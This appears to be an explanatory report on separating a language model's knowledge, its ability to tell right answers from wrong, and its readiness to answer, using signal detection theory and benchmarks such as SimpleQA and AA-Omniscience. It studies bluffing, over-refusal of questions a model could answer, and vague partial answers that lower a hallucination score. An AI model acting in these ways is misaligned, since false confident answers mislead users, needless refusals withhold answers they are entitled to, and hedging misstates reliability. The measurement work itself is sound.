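# Separating knowledge from willingness to answer in measuring language model hallucination

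## What does a hallucination score mix together?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation and three dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. Researchers count such errors with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and report an error rate or hallucination rate. A high rate can occur because the model knows little, because it cannot tell what it knows from what it does not, or because it answers when it should have said "I don't know", and the rate alone does not show which.

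The simplest benchmarks of this kind ask short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up online both count as not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a reply that correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded incorrect.

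An abstention is a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly for any refusal to answer, including refusals because a request is dangerous or asks for a personal opinion. But a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know the chemistry, so counting safety refusals does not measure knowledge. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for the limits of what models know, records policy refusals separately from abstentions.

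The questions are also closed-book, meaning that the model has no search tool or document to consult and has to rely on what is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) call accuracy under these conditions parametric factuality in *SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. Each question has a known answer. Much other work on abstention uses unanswerable questions, but *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how prompts affect abstention, excludes them because declining is the correct response for anybody. When a model abstains on a question with a known answer, a researcher can make it guess and find out whether it would have been right.

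Errors that contradict the prompt fall outside this scope. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained the information needed to answer it, so the failure had little to do with stored facts. Long replies with dozens of claims are a separate case, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to them.

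### Three models with the same knowledge

The number of wrong answers on such a test depends on three properties of the model.

The most obvious component of a hallucination score is how much the model knows. The working measure of this is forced-answer accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right when it is told to always give its best guess. This includes some lucky guesses, but it does not depend on how willing the model is to answer.

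Discrimination is how well the model's pattern of answering and abstaining, or its confidence, separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. A model with perfect discrimination would answer every question it would get right and abstain on the rest.

The threshold is how much evidence the model needs before it answers. With a low threshold, the model will give a date based on only a weak association between that date and a name. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, provides standard measures for discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c).

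To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, suppose three models face the same 100 questions, and each would get 40 right if it had to answer all of them. They behave differently when allowed to abstain.

| Model | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Abstained, would have been right | Abstained, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

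Model A answers every question. Model B answers 50, mostly ones it can get right. Model C also answers 50, but these are chosen at random, so 40% of its answers are right, the same share as if it had answered the whole set.

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, is 40% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C. Wrong guesses lose no points, so a ranking by accuracy alone puts A first even though it makes four times as many false statements as B. Real pairs of models show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

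B and C know the same amount and have the same coverage, meaning that they answer the same share of the questions. They differ in discrimination, which gives B 15 more right answers than C and half as many wrong ones.

Model A has the most wrong answers, but we can't tell why from its counts. Because it never abstains, we don't know whether it could have picked out its weak answers. It could equally have B's discrimination or C's, with a threshold so low that every answer clears it. The count of wrong answers also doesn't determine how much a model knows. A model that would get only 20 right under forced answering, and that answered 75 questions chosen at random, would on average get 15 right and 60 wrong. It would have as many wrong answers as model A despite knowing half as much and abstaining on some questions.

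Converting the number of wrong answers to a rate does not remove the difficulty, and researchers use different denominators. OpenAI divides by all the questions, which gives hallucination rates of 60% for A, 15% for B and 30% for C. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides by the replies that were not fully right, including abstentions, which gives 100% for A, about 23% for B and about 38% for C. One can also divide by the number of attempted answers, which gives the complement of a figure that Wei and colleagues publish for SimpleQA. A and C then tie at 60%, even though C makes half as many false statements, and B scores 30%. Each rate is a reasonable way to measure some aspect of reliability, but each depends on both discrimination and the threshold, so two models can have the same rate for different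 reasons.

The share of right answers is also a poor measure of knowledge when models can abstain. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws questions from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, and interprets this as equal breadth of knowledge. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% of questions and Gemma on under 3%. Llama would presumably have got some of those questions right if it had guessed, so it may well know more than Gemma. Treating the share of right answers as a measure of knowledge would also imply that model C knows half as much as model A.

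### Bluffing and over-refusal

Bluffing is one of two named mistakes in deciding whether to answer. It means answering as if one knew when one's chance of being right is too low to justify it. Kalai and colleagues take the word from written exams, where students write something plausible because a blank answer would earn nothing. Here the term describes a way of answering and does not imply intent to deceive.

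Whether an answer's chance of being right is too low depends on how much harm an error would do. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same four researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. An answer with a 40% chance of being right may be a fair attempt in a quiz, but giving an answer with the same chance in a pharmacy may be bluffing.

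Bluffs and wrong answers therefore only partly overlap. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, and the correct guess is still a bluff. A model may also have learned a false date from a careless source and have every internal sign that the date is right. Its answer is a hallucination, since it is plausible and false, but not a bluff. A benchmark that grades only the final text cannot tell which answers are bluffs.

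Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which a model abstains on a question it would have answered correctly. Model B does this 5 times and model C 20 times. The term here does not refer to refusals on safety grounds. *Know2Guess* calls it "unnecessary abstention" and counts it separately from productive abstention.

An ordinary benchmark run does not reveal over-refusal. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a paper on training models to check their own answers, treats the decision to answer as a prediction that the model knows the answer, and sorts results by whether the model knew the answer and whether it answered or abstained. Answered questions are easy to sort because the grader can see whether the answer was right. Sorting abstentions requires an oracle, or an estimate from repeatedly sampling the model's answers, because "I don't know" looks the same whether or not a correct answer was available.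 Published scores normally leave out the last two columns in the table of models A, B and C.

### Why the cause matters

People sometimes treat knowledge and discrimination as the same thing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies psychological measurement to AI, attributes some hallucinations to lack of knowledge, which it classes as a failure of sensitivity (another word for discrimination), and others to too liberal a criterion for responding, which is the low threshold. But a model can know very little and still discriminate well. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out which of its answers to trust. Knowledge and discrimination need separate measurements, and they respond to different remedies.

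If model A lacks facts, it needs more training data, more parameters or access to search. Suppose further training taught A another 20 of the answers. It would then get 60 right and 40 wrong, and its hallucination count would fall by a third even though it was no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts rather than better recognising where their knowledge ends. If they are right, a falling error rate from one model generation to the next is weak evidence of better self-assessment.

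A model may fail to produce a fact because it never stored it, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model had to say what the band Oasis did at the Boardwalk club, and also which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them.

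More training data would do little for a fact the model already stores. Letting models reason before they answered recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they failed to recall directly. The near-complete storage may be partly due to the use of Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training material. Requiring four correct answers is also stricter than a benchmark that asks once. Still, the result shows that forced-answer accuracy measures only the facts a model can retrieve under the test conditions, which may be fewer than the facts it stores.

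A model with poor discrimination needs better self-assessment. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried one simple method, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. A badly placed threshold is easier to correct, at least in principle, because different instructions or rewards may be enough. Cacioli (2026) makes a similar division in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Under this division, models that cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones need better training data or a better architecture, while models that can tell but express their confidence badly need recalibration rather than retraining.

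The effect of changing a model's threshold for answering depends on its discrimination. Suppose an operator instructs model A to be more careful, and it now answers only half the questions. If A has B's discrimination, it will make 45 fewer errors and give 5 fewer right answers. If it has C's, it will make 30 fewer errors and give 20 fewer right answers. An operator who has seen only A's 60 wrong answers cannot tell which result to expect until A has had a reason to abstain.

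## How does signal detection theory separate discrimination from the threshold?

Signal detection theory describes how an observer makes yes-or-no decisions from unreliable evidence. It separately estimates how good the evidence was and how much of it the observer needed before saying yes. Engineers and mathematicians developed the theory in the early 1950s for signals in noisy communication channels. David Green and John Swets summarised the early work in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Psychologists use the theory to study perception and memory, and doctors use it to assess diagnostic tests.

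*Signal Detection Theory*, a review chapter by Landy, gives the example of someone on a foggy night who has to decide whether a person is approaching. The sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline combine into one number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than a real pedestrian. Over many occasions, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for "somebody there" (signal) and one for "nobody there" (noise). The observer doesn't know which curve the evidence came from, so they can only choose a threshold and say yes whenever the evidence exceeds it.

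For a language model deciding whether to answer, the signal cases are the questions it would get right and the noise cases are the ones it would get wrong. Saying yes means answering. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| It would be right | Hit: a right answer | Miss: an over-refusal |
| It would be wrong | False alarm: a wrong answer | Correct rejection: a justified abstention |

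Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of error. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong answers but more over-refusals, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a wider gap between the curves.

### Computing d′ and c

The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate (H) is the proportion the model answers of the questions it would get right, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the proportion it answers of the questions it would get wrong. The function z converts a proportion p into the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function Φ converts a point back into a proportion.

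The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between their means. If the zero point is halfway between the curves, the signal curve has its mean at d′/2 and the noise curve at −d′/2. The threshold, c, is a position on the same scale. The hit rate is the part of the signal curve above the threshold, or Φ(d′/2 − c), and the false-alarm rate is the part of the noise curve above it, or Φ(−d′/2 − c). Applying z to both rates and solving the two equations gives

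d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A positive c means that the model is cautious, and a negative c means that it answers readily. Some authors put the zero elsewhere. Landy, for example, measures c from the mean of the noise curve, so subtracting d′/2 from his values makes them comparable.

Model B in the opening example answered 35 of the 40 questions it would get right and 15 of the 60 it would get wrong. Its hit rate is 0.875 and its false-alarm rate is 0.25, so d′ = 1.15 − (−0.67), or about 1.82. Its c is about −0.24, which means it is slightly more ready to answer than it would be with a threshold at the midpoint. Model C answered half of each group, so both z values are 0, and so are d′ and c. Because C's two curves coincide, moving its threshold would change only how many questions it answers, so a c of 0 does not mean that the threshold is sensible.

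Accuracy depends on both discrimination and the threshold. Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* compares two people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the second says it to 98% and 50%. They discriminate equally well, with a d′ of 2.0, and differ only in their threshold, c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second. Yet their overall accuracy is 84% and 74%, which makes the first person's memory look better.

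Model A, which answers everything, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1. No finite point on a bell curve has the whole curve below it, so z(1) is infinite. That makes d′ infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and c minus infinity. A standard correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of questions in that group. For model A this gives a d′ of about −0.15 and a c of about −2.32. The d′ is an artefact of the unequal group sizes (40 and 60 questions), and any model that answered everything with the same accuracy would get the same value. Wixted recommends changing the procedure when many rates are this extreme, which for model A would mean giving it a reason to abstain.

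Neither formula measures how much the model knows. That quantity enters as the proportion of signal cases, which is forced-answer accuracy. If K stands for forced-answer accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

(1 − K) × FA = (1 − K) × Φ(−d′/2 − c)

For model B this is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, the hallucination rate given by OpenAI's method. A benchmark that reports only this rate gives one equation with three unknowns.

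### What payoffs should change

The theory's central prediction is that changing the payoffs moves the threshold but does not change d′. An airport baggage screener who would lose their job for missing a weapon should search more suitcases, but the penalty does not make the X-ray image clearer. The threshold should also depend on how common the signal is. Because weapons are rare, the screener has a reason to search fewer suitcases.

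Landy derives the best threshold for any combination of payoffs and frequencies. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer when the evidence is at least β times as likely under the signal curve as under the noise curve, where β = L(1 − K)/K. On the scale used here, the best threshold is c = ln(β)/d′. For model B, the best c is about +0.22 if a wrong answer loses 1 point and about +0.82 if it loses 3. Its actual threshold of −0.24 is too low in both cases.

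When the payoffs change, people usually move their thresholds in the predicted direction, but not as far as the theory recommends. The theory also predicts that such changes do not affect sensitivity, which *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes as a presumption. This presumption needs a separate test for language models, because a new prompt or a round of training could change the evidence as well as the threshold.

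### ROC curves and unequal variance

If d′ stays fixed while the threshold moves, H and FA change together predictably. The theory gives the following values for model B.

| Threshold c | H | FA | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 39 | 32 |
| −0.24 (actual) | 0.875 | 0.25 | 35 | 15 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 33 | 11 |
| +1 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 19 | 2 |

A graph of H against FA over all thresholds is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the model never answers, to the top right, where it always answers. Better discrimination bends the curve toward the top left. Model C's curve is the straight diagonal. Model A is at the top right corner, where every ROC curve ends, so its behaviour does not show which curve it is on.

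The area under the curve (AUC) summarises discrimination over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal case has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen noise case. Under equal variance, the difference between two such pieces of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

This gives about 0.90 for model B and 0.5, which is chance, for model C.

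The figure for model B depends on an assumption about the shape of its curve, because one run with an abstention option gives only one point. Researchers can get more points by changing the instructions or payoffs between runs, or by collecting confidence ratings. With a five-level rating, they can count only level 5 as a yes, then levels 4 and 5, and so on, which gives four points from one run.

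Researchers can check the equal-variance assumption if they have several points. In theory, plotting z(H) against z(FA) should give a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation of the noise curve divided by that of the signal curve. A slope of 1 means equal variance. A slope below 1 means the evidence varies more for right answers than for wrong ones. This could happen if a model had seen some of the facts it knows thousands of times and others only once or twice.

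When the slope is not 1, d′ from a single point changes with the threshold. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.8. At a low threshold, it answers 93.3% of the questions it would get right and 50% of those it would get wrong, so its d′ is 1.50. At a higher threshold on the same curve, those rates fall to 68.3% and 10%, and d′ rises to 1.76. The model appears to discriminate better only because it has become more cautious. Comparing a cautious model with a bold one can produce the same error.

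The measure d_a corrects for this by using the average of the two variances:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

The term in square brackets is the height at which the straight line crosses the vertical axis. In the example, d_a is 1.66 at both thresholds. d_a equals d′ when s is 1, and AUC = Φ(d_a/√2) holds whether or not the variances are equal. AUC can also be computed directly from the plotted points, without assuming bell curves.

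Some theories reject graded evidence. In a simple two-state theory, an observer either detects the signal or does not, and sometimes gives an answer that contradicts that state. Similarly, a language model would either have a fact or be guessing. Such theories predict ROC curves made of straight segments. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found that the z-transformed ROC curves of four small models were almost perfectly straight, as the bell-curve theory predicts.

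### Three ways to apply the theory to question answering

The theory needs two kinds of case and a yes-or-no response, and researchers have chosen these in three different ways. The resulting values of d′ or AUC measure different abilities, even though the formulas are the same.

| Mapping | Signal cases | Noise cases | What counts as yes | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or abstain | Questions the model would get right | Questions it would get wrong | The model answers | Choosing which questions to answer |
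| Confidence score | Right answers it gave | Wrong answers it gave | Confidence exceeds a cut-off | Having confidence that tracks correctness |
| Answerability | Questions that have an answer | Questions that have none | The model answers | Recognising unanswerable questions |

The answer-or-abstain mapping, used for models A, B and C, requires two passes over the same questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice items with four options and had each model choose one. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Comparing the two passes shows which abstentions were over-refusals. A low d′ under this mapping may mean that the model has no useful evidence about its own accuracy, or that it has such evidence but does not act on it.

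The confidence-score mapping does not require abstentions. In Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the model always answers, and the evidence is the average log-probability it assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. This can reveal discrimination in a model like A. If its wrong answers have lower probabilities than its right ones, an operator could use the score to withhold low-scoring answers. The paper also reports values of c, but because the models were not choosing whether to answer, these values describe where the confidence scores lie, not how willing the models are to answer.

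AUC under this mapping depends only on the order of the scores, so it is independent of calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. This person discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. Conversely, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors.

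A model can have a good confidence score and still abstain badly. Model C abstains at random, but its answer probabilities might still separate right answers from wrong ones very well. A single score can also miss some of what influences abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would abstain even after they took its answer probabilities into account, although stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

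The answerability mapping sorts questions by whether they have an answer, not by whether the model knows it. For example, nobody can name the winner of a prize in a year when the committee did not award it. A model could spot every such question and still invent a winner for each awarded prize it knew nothing about. Its discrimination would be perfect under the answerability mapping, but it would look like model A under the answer-or-abstain mapping with only awarded prizes. A test also needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score if every question is unanswerable. Wixted calls testing only one kind of case a surprisingly common mistake in psychology.

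*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents, which are models that carry out tasks. Some of its tasks call for action and others for abstention. It treats abstaining as the yes response, so a hit is a justified abstention. Treating action as the yes response, as this report does, leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. GPT-5.5 has a c of 0.47 on the benchmark, or −0.47 in this report's convention, which indicates a leaning toward action.

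The threshold is harder to compare across benchmarks than discrimination is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models act, including when they call a software tool. On one tool-calling benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. In signal detection theory, this is a difference in threshold. Dong and colleagues warn, however, that c is relative to each benchmark's mix of examples. It measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when the examples become easier or harder. A c of 0 may therefore correspond to different strengths of evidence on different benchmarks.

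The answer-or-abstain mapping has a related problem even on a single benchmark. Each model's own knowledge determines which questions count as signal and which as noise, so two models with different knowledge face different discrimination tasks.

### Judgements about the world and about one's own answer

Psychologists distinguish Type 1 from Type 2 judgements. A Type 1 judgement is about the world, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A Type 2 judgement, usually a confidence rating, is about whether one's own Type 1 judgement was correct. These terms are unrelated to type I and type II errors in statistics. In a Type 2 analysis, a hit is high confidence in a correct response, and a false alarm is high confidence in an incorrect one.

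Deciding whether to answer a factual question is closer to a Type 2 judgement, because it depends on whether the model's own answer would be right. Recognising an unanswerable question is closer to Type 1. The labels are not always used consistently. Cacioli called the same kind of log-probability analysis Type 1 in his earlier paper and Type 2 in the later one.

A model might also abstain without assessing any particular answer, for instance because questions on obscure topics tend to be hard. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting abstention from models' confidence when they were forced to answer, and from each question's difficulty, semantic content and available outside information. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other predictors. At least in this multiple-choice setting, models seemed to decide whether to abstain mostly by judging their own answers.

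*The future of metacognition research* explains that the Type 2 AUC depends on how well someone performs the original task (Type 1 performance), but not on whether they generally give high or low confidence ratings. When two kinds of stimulus are easy to tell apart, correct responses tend to rest on strong evidence, so confidence separates them from errors more easily. A higher Type 2 AUC by itself may therefore mean only that the original task was easier.

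Maniscalco and Lau developed a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this problem. It is the Type 1 d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′/d′

Suppose someone's d′ on a task is 2.0, but their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5. Their M-ratio is 1.5 divided by 2.0, or 0.75. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information available from the original judgement. A lower ratio means that some of that information was lost, and a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on additional information.

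Correcting for task performance can reverse a comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean had models classify sentences by sentiment and by whether they came from speech or writing. Mistral-Medium-2508 on the speech task had a lower Type 2 AUC than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the sentiment task, but a higher M-ratio, meaning that its confidence ratings reflected more of the evidence available to it, even though that evidence was weaker. However, Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) found that the M-ratio still depends weakly on task performance, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) found that it has poor test-retest reliability with the usual number of trials.

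Open-ended factual questions pose a more basic problem for the M-ratio. It was designed for tasks with two possible responses, but a question such as "When was she born?" has thousands of possible answers. Cacioli points out that if researchers relabel the answers as correct and incorrect to run the calculation, both d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. He compared models by their M-ratios in an earlier version of his paper but dropped the measure for this reason.

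Without a separate Type 1 d′, a low AUC on factual questions is ambiguous. The model may have had no internal evidence that its answer was wrong, or it may have had such evidence but not reflected it in its confidence score. Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the proportion of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. This measure does not require two alternatives or normal distributions, but it does not resolve the ambiguity. It ranked his four models in the same order as AUC on both sets of questions.

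## How are the three quantities estimated from a benchmark?

Estimating d′ and c for a model's decisions to answer or abstain requires running the model twice on the same questions. The model may abstain in the first run but must always give its best guess in the second. The second run also gives forced-answer accuracy. The best-known benchmarks include only the first run.

### Three benchmarks of short factual questions

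SimpleQA has 4,326 questions that were meant to be hard for the models of 2024. A question qualified only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong and a second person independently gave the same answer as the question's writer. Wei and colleagues report the share of questions a model gets right, the share it gets right among those it attempts, and an F-score that combines the two. GPT-4o got 38.2% right, got 60.8% wrong and abstained on 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, got 36.1% wrong and abstained on 35.0%. GPT-4o may know more, but we can't tell from these figures because Claude left so many questions unanswered.

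SimpleQA Verified reports the same measures on 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates and questions with wrong or disputed reference answers, balanced the topics and rewrote the grader's instructions. When they published it in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6 out of 100.

AA-Omniscience originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system built on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and remove any that were ambiguous or too easy. The answer to one question, for example, is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). In the prompt, they tell the model to give just the answer and that admitting it doesn't know is better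 than answering wrongly. Any threshold estimated from the benchmark therefore describes how a model behaves under those instructions.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "25" is partially correct. The benchmark reports accuracy, an index equal to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and a hallucination rate:

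hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

### A worked example with two runs

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues report both runs for two small OpenAI models.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Free to abstain: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Free to abstain: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Free to abstain: abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told always to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |

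In the first run, o4-mini appears to know more than GPT-5-mini. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores 1.6 points higher. That difference is too small to show that GPT-5-mini knows more, but it gives no sign that it knows less.

The estimates of d′ and c below are a new calculation from these percentages, not results from the paper. They assume that a model would get the same questions right in both runs. GPT-5-mini then abstained on 21.8 − 16.0 = 5.8% of all questions that it would have got right. Its other abstentions, on 57.4% of all questions, were justified. This gives

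H = 16.0/21.8 ≈ 0.73

FA = 20.8/78.2 ≈ 0.27

d′ = 0.625 − (−0.625) ≈ 1.25

c ≈ 0

If the two evidence curves have equal variance, the AUC is about 0.81. GPT-5-mini's abstentions were therefore far from random, but it abstained on about 27% of the questions it would have got right and answered about 27% of those it would have got wrong. It gave more wrong answers than right ones because there were 3.6 times as many questions it would have got wrong as questions it would have got right. A c of 0 is also a low threshold for a test this hard. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the formula for the best threshold would give about +1.0.

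The same calculation fails for o4-mini because it gives an impossible hit rate of 20.6/20.2, or 102%. Some answers must have changed from right to wrong between the runs.

A more careful analysis can't make the estimate of o4-mini's d′ reliable, because the model abstained on only 2.6% of the questions. Its d′ is unbounded if it would have got none of those right (a hit rate of 1), about 0.6 if it would have got 5% right, and 0 if it would have got 21% right, the same share as among the questions it answered. Forced-answer accuracy changes by only about 0.55 percentage points across this whole range, from perfect recognition of its errors to none, and the model's measured accuracy differs between the two runs by almost that much. The data do show that o4-mini has a very low threshold and answers about 96–97% of the questions it would get wrong.

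### Answers that change between runs

The assumption that the same questions are right in both runs is also only approximately true for GPT-5-mini. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an instruction to guess may change how a model reasons as well as whether it answers.

Changes between the two runs affect the estimates only if they don't cancel out. Suppose GPT-5-mini answers 36.8% of the questions in the first run. In the second run, some of its right answers to those questions become wrong, and an equal number of its wrong answers become right. Using the second run to decide which questions it knows then gives the same H and FA as using the first.

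| Net change in right answers among the questions GPT-5-mini chose to answer | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points more in the forced run | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.64 | −0.12 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 points fewer in the forced run | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.91 | +0.09 |

The o4-mini results give a rough idea of how large a net change to expect. Because o4-mini answered almost everything in both runs, its two accuracy figures cover nearly the same questions. They imply a net loss of 0.4 to about 1 point, depending on how many of its abstentions would have been right. A change of 1 point in either direction would put GPT-5-mini's d′ between about 1.1 and 1.4. This supports the conclusion that GPT-5-mini discriminates moderately well, although the two models may respond to the instruction differently.

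Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found almost no variation in their index, so they score each model on one run. One run is enough to rank models, but the stable index doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because a model could get different questions right in each run and still have the same total.

The most direct remedy is to repeat the forced run and use the model's chance of being right instead of the result of a single guess. If a model gets a question right in seven of ten attempts, the question can count as 0.7 known and 0.3 unknown. Dong and colleagues use a related method for decisions about when to act. They give each question an evidence score and fit a curve to how often the model says yes as the score rises. The curve's slope replaces d′, and the point where it crosses replaces c. For factual questions, the share of correct forced answers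 could serve as the score.

Researchers could also hold the answer fixed by asking the model to answer first and then choose whether to submit or withdraw that answer. Cacioli found that varying temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, also changed the answers being judged. Fixing the answer avoids this problem, but deciding whether to withdraw a written answer may not be the same task as deciding whether to attempt one.

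### How the published hallucination rate differs from the false-alarm rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, describes its hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined. This is close to the false-alarm rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model would get wrong. But the denominator of the published rate also includes abstentions on questions the model would have got right.

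For GPT-5-mini, the denominator is 84.0% of the questions instead of 78.2%, and the rate is 24.8% instead of 26.6%. The difference is small because GPT-5-mini knows few of the answers. Other papers use the same name for quantities that differ much more. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which tests having models question themselves before they answer, divides wrong answers by all questions, as OpenAI does.

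| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Wrong answers among replies that were not correct (AA-Omniscience) | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Wrong answers among attempted questions | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| False-alarm rate (requires a forced run) | 26.6% | about 96–97% |

If there are no partial answers, the published rate is related to the false-alarm rate by

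published rate = FA × (1 − K)/(1 − K × H)

where K is forced-answer accuracy. The two are equal only if the model never over-refuses. Otherwise the published rate is lower, and the gap grows with the model's knowledge. If a model kept GPT-5-mini's hit rate and false-alarm rate but knew 70% of the answers, its published rate would fall from 25% to 16%. If it knew 90%, the rate would be 8%. It would still answer 27% of the questions it would get wrong, so an improvement in the published rate may come entirely from extra knowledge.

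Partial answers also lower the rate, because they count in the denominator but not in the numerator. A model that replaced wrong answers with vague ones would appear to hallucinate less without abstaining more often.

### Leaders on accuracy and leaders on hallucination rate

The models that get the most questions right rarely have the lowest hallucination rates. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) were the most accurate. Both got 39% of questions right, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but got only 16% right.

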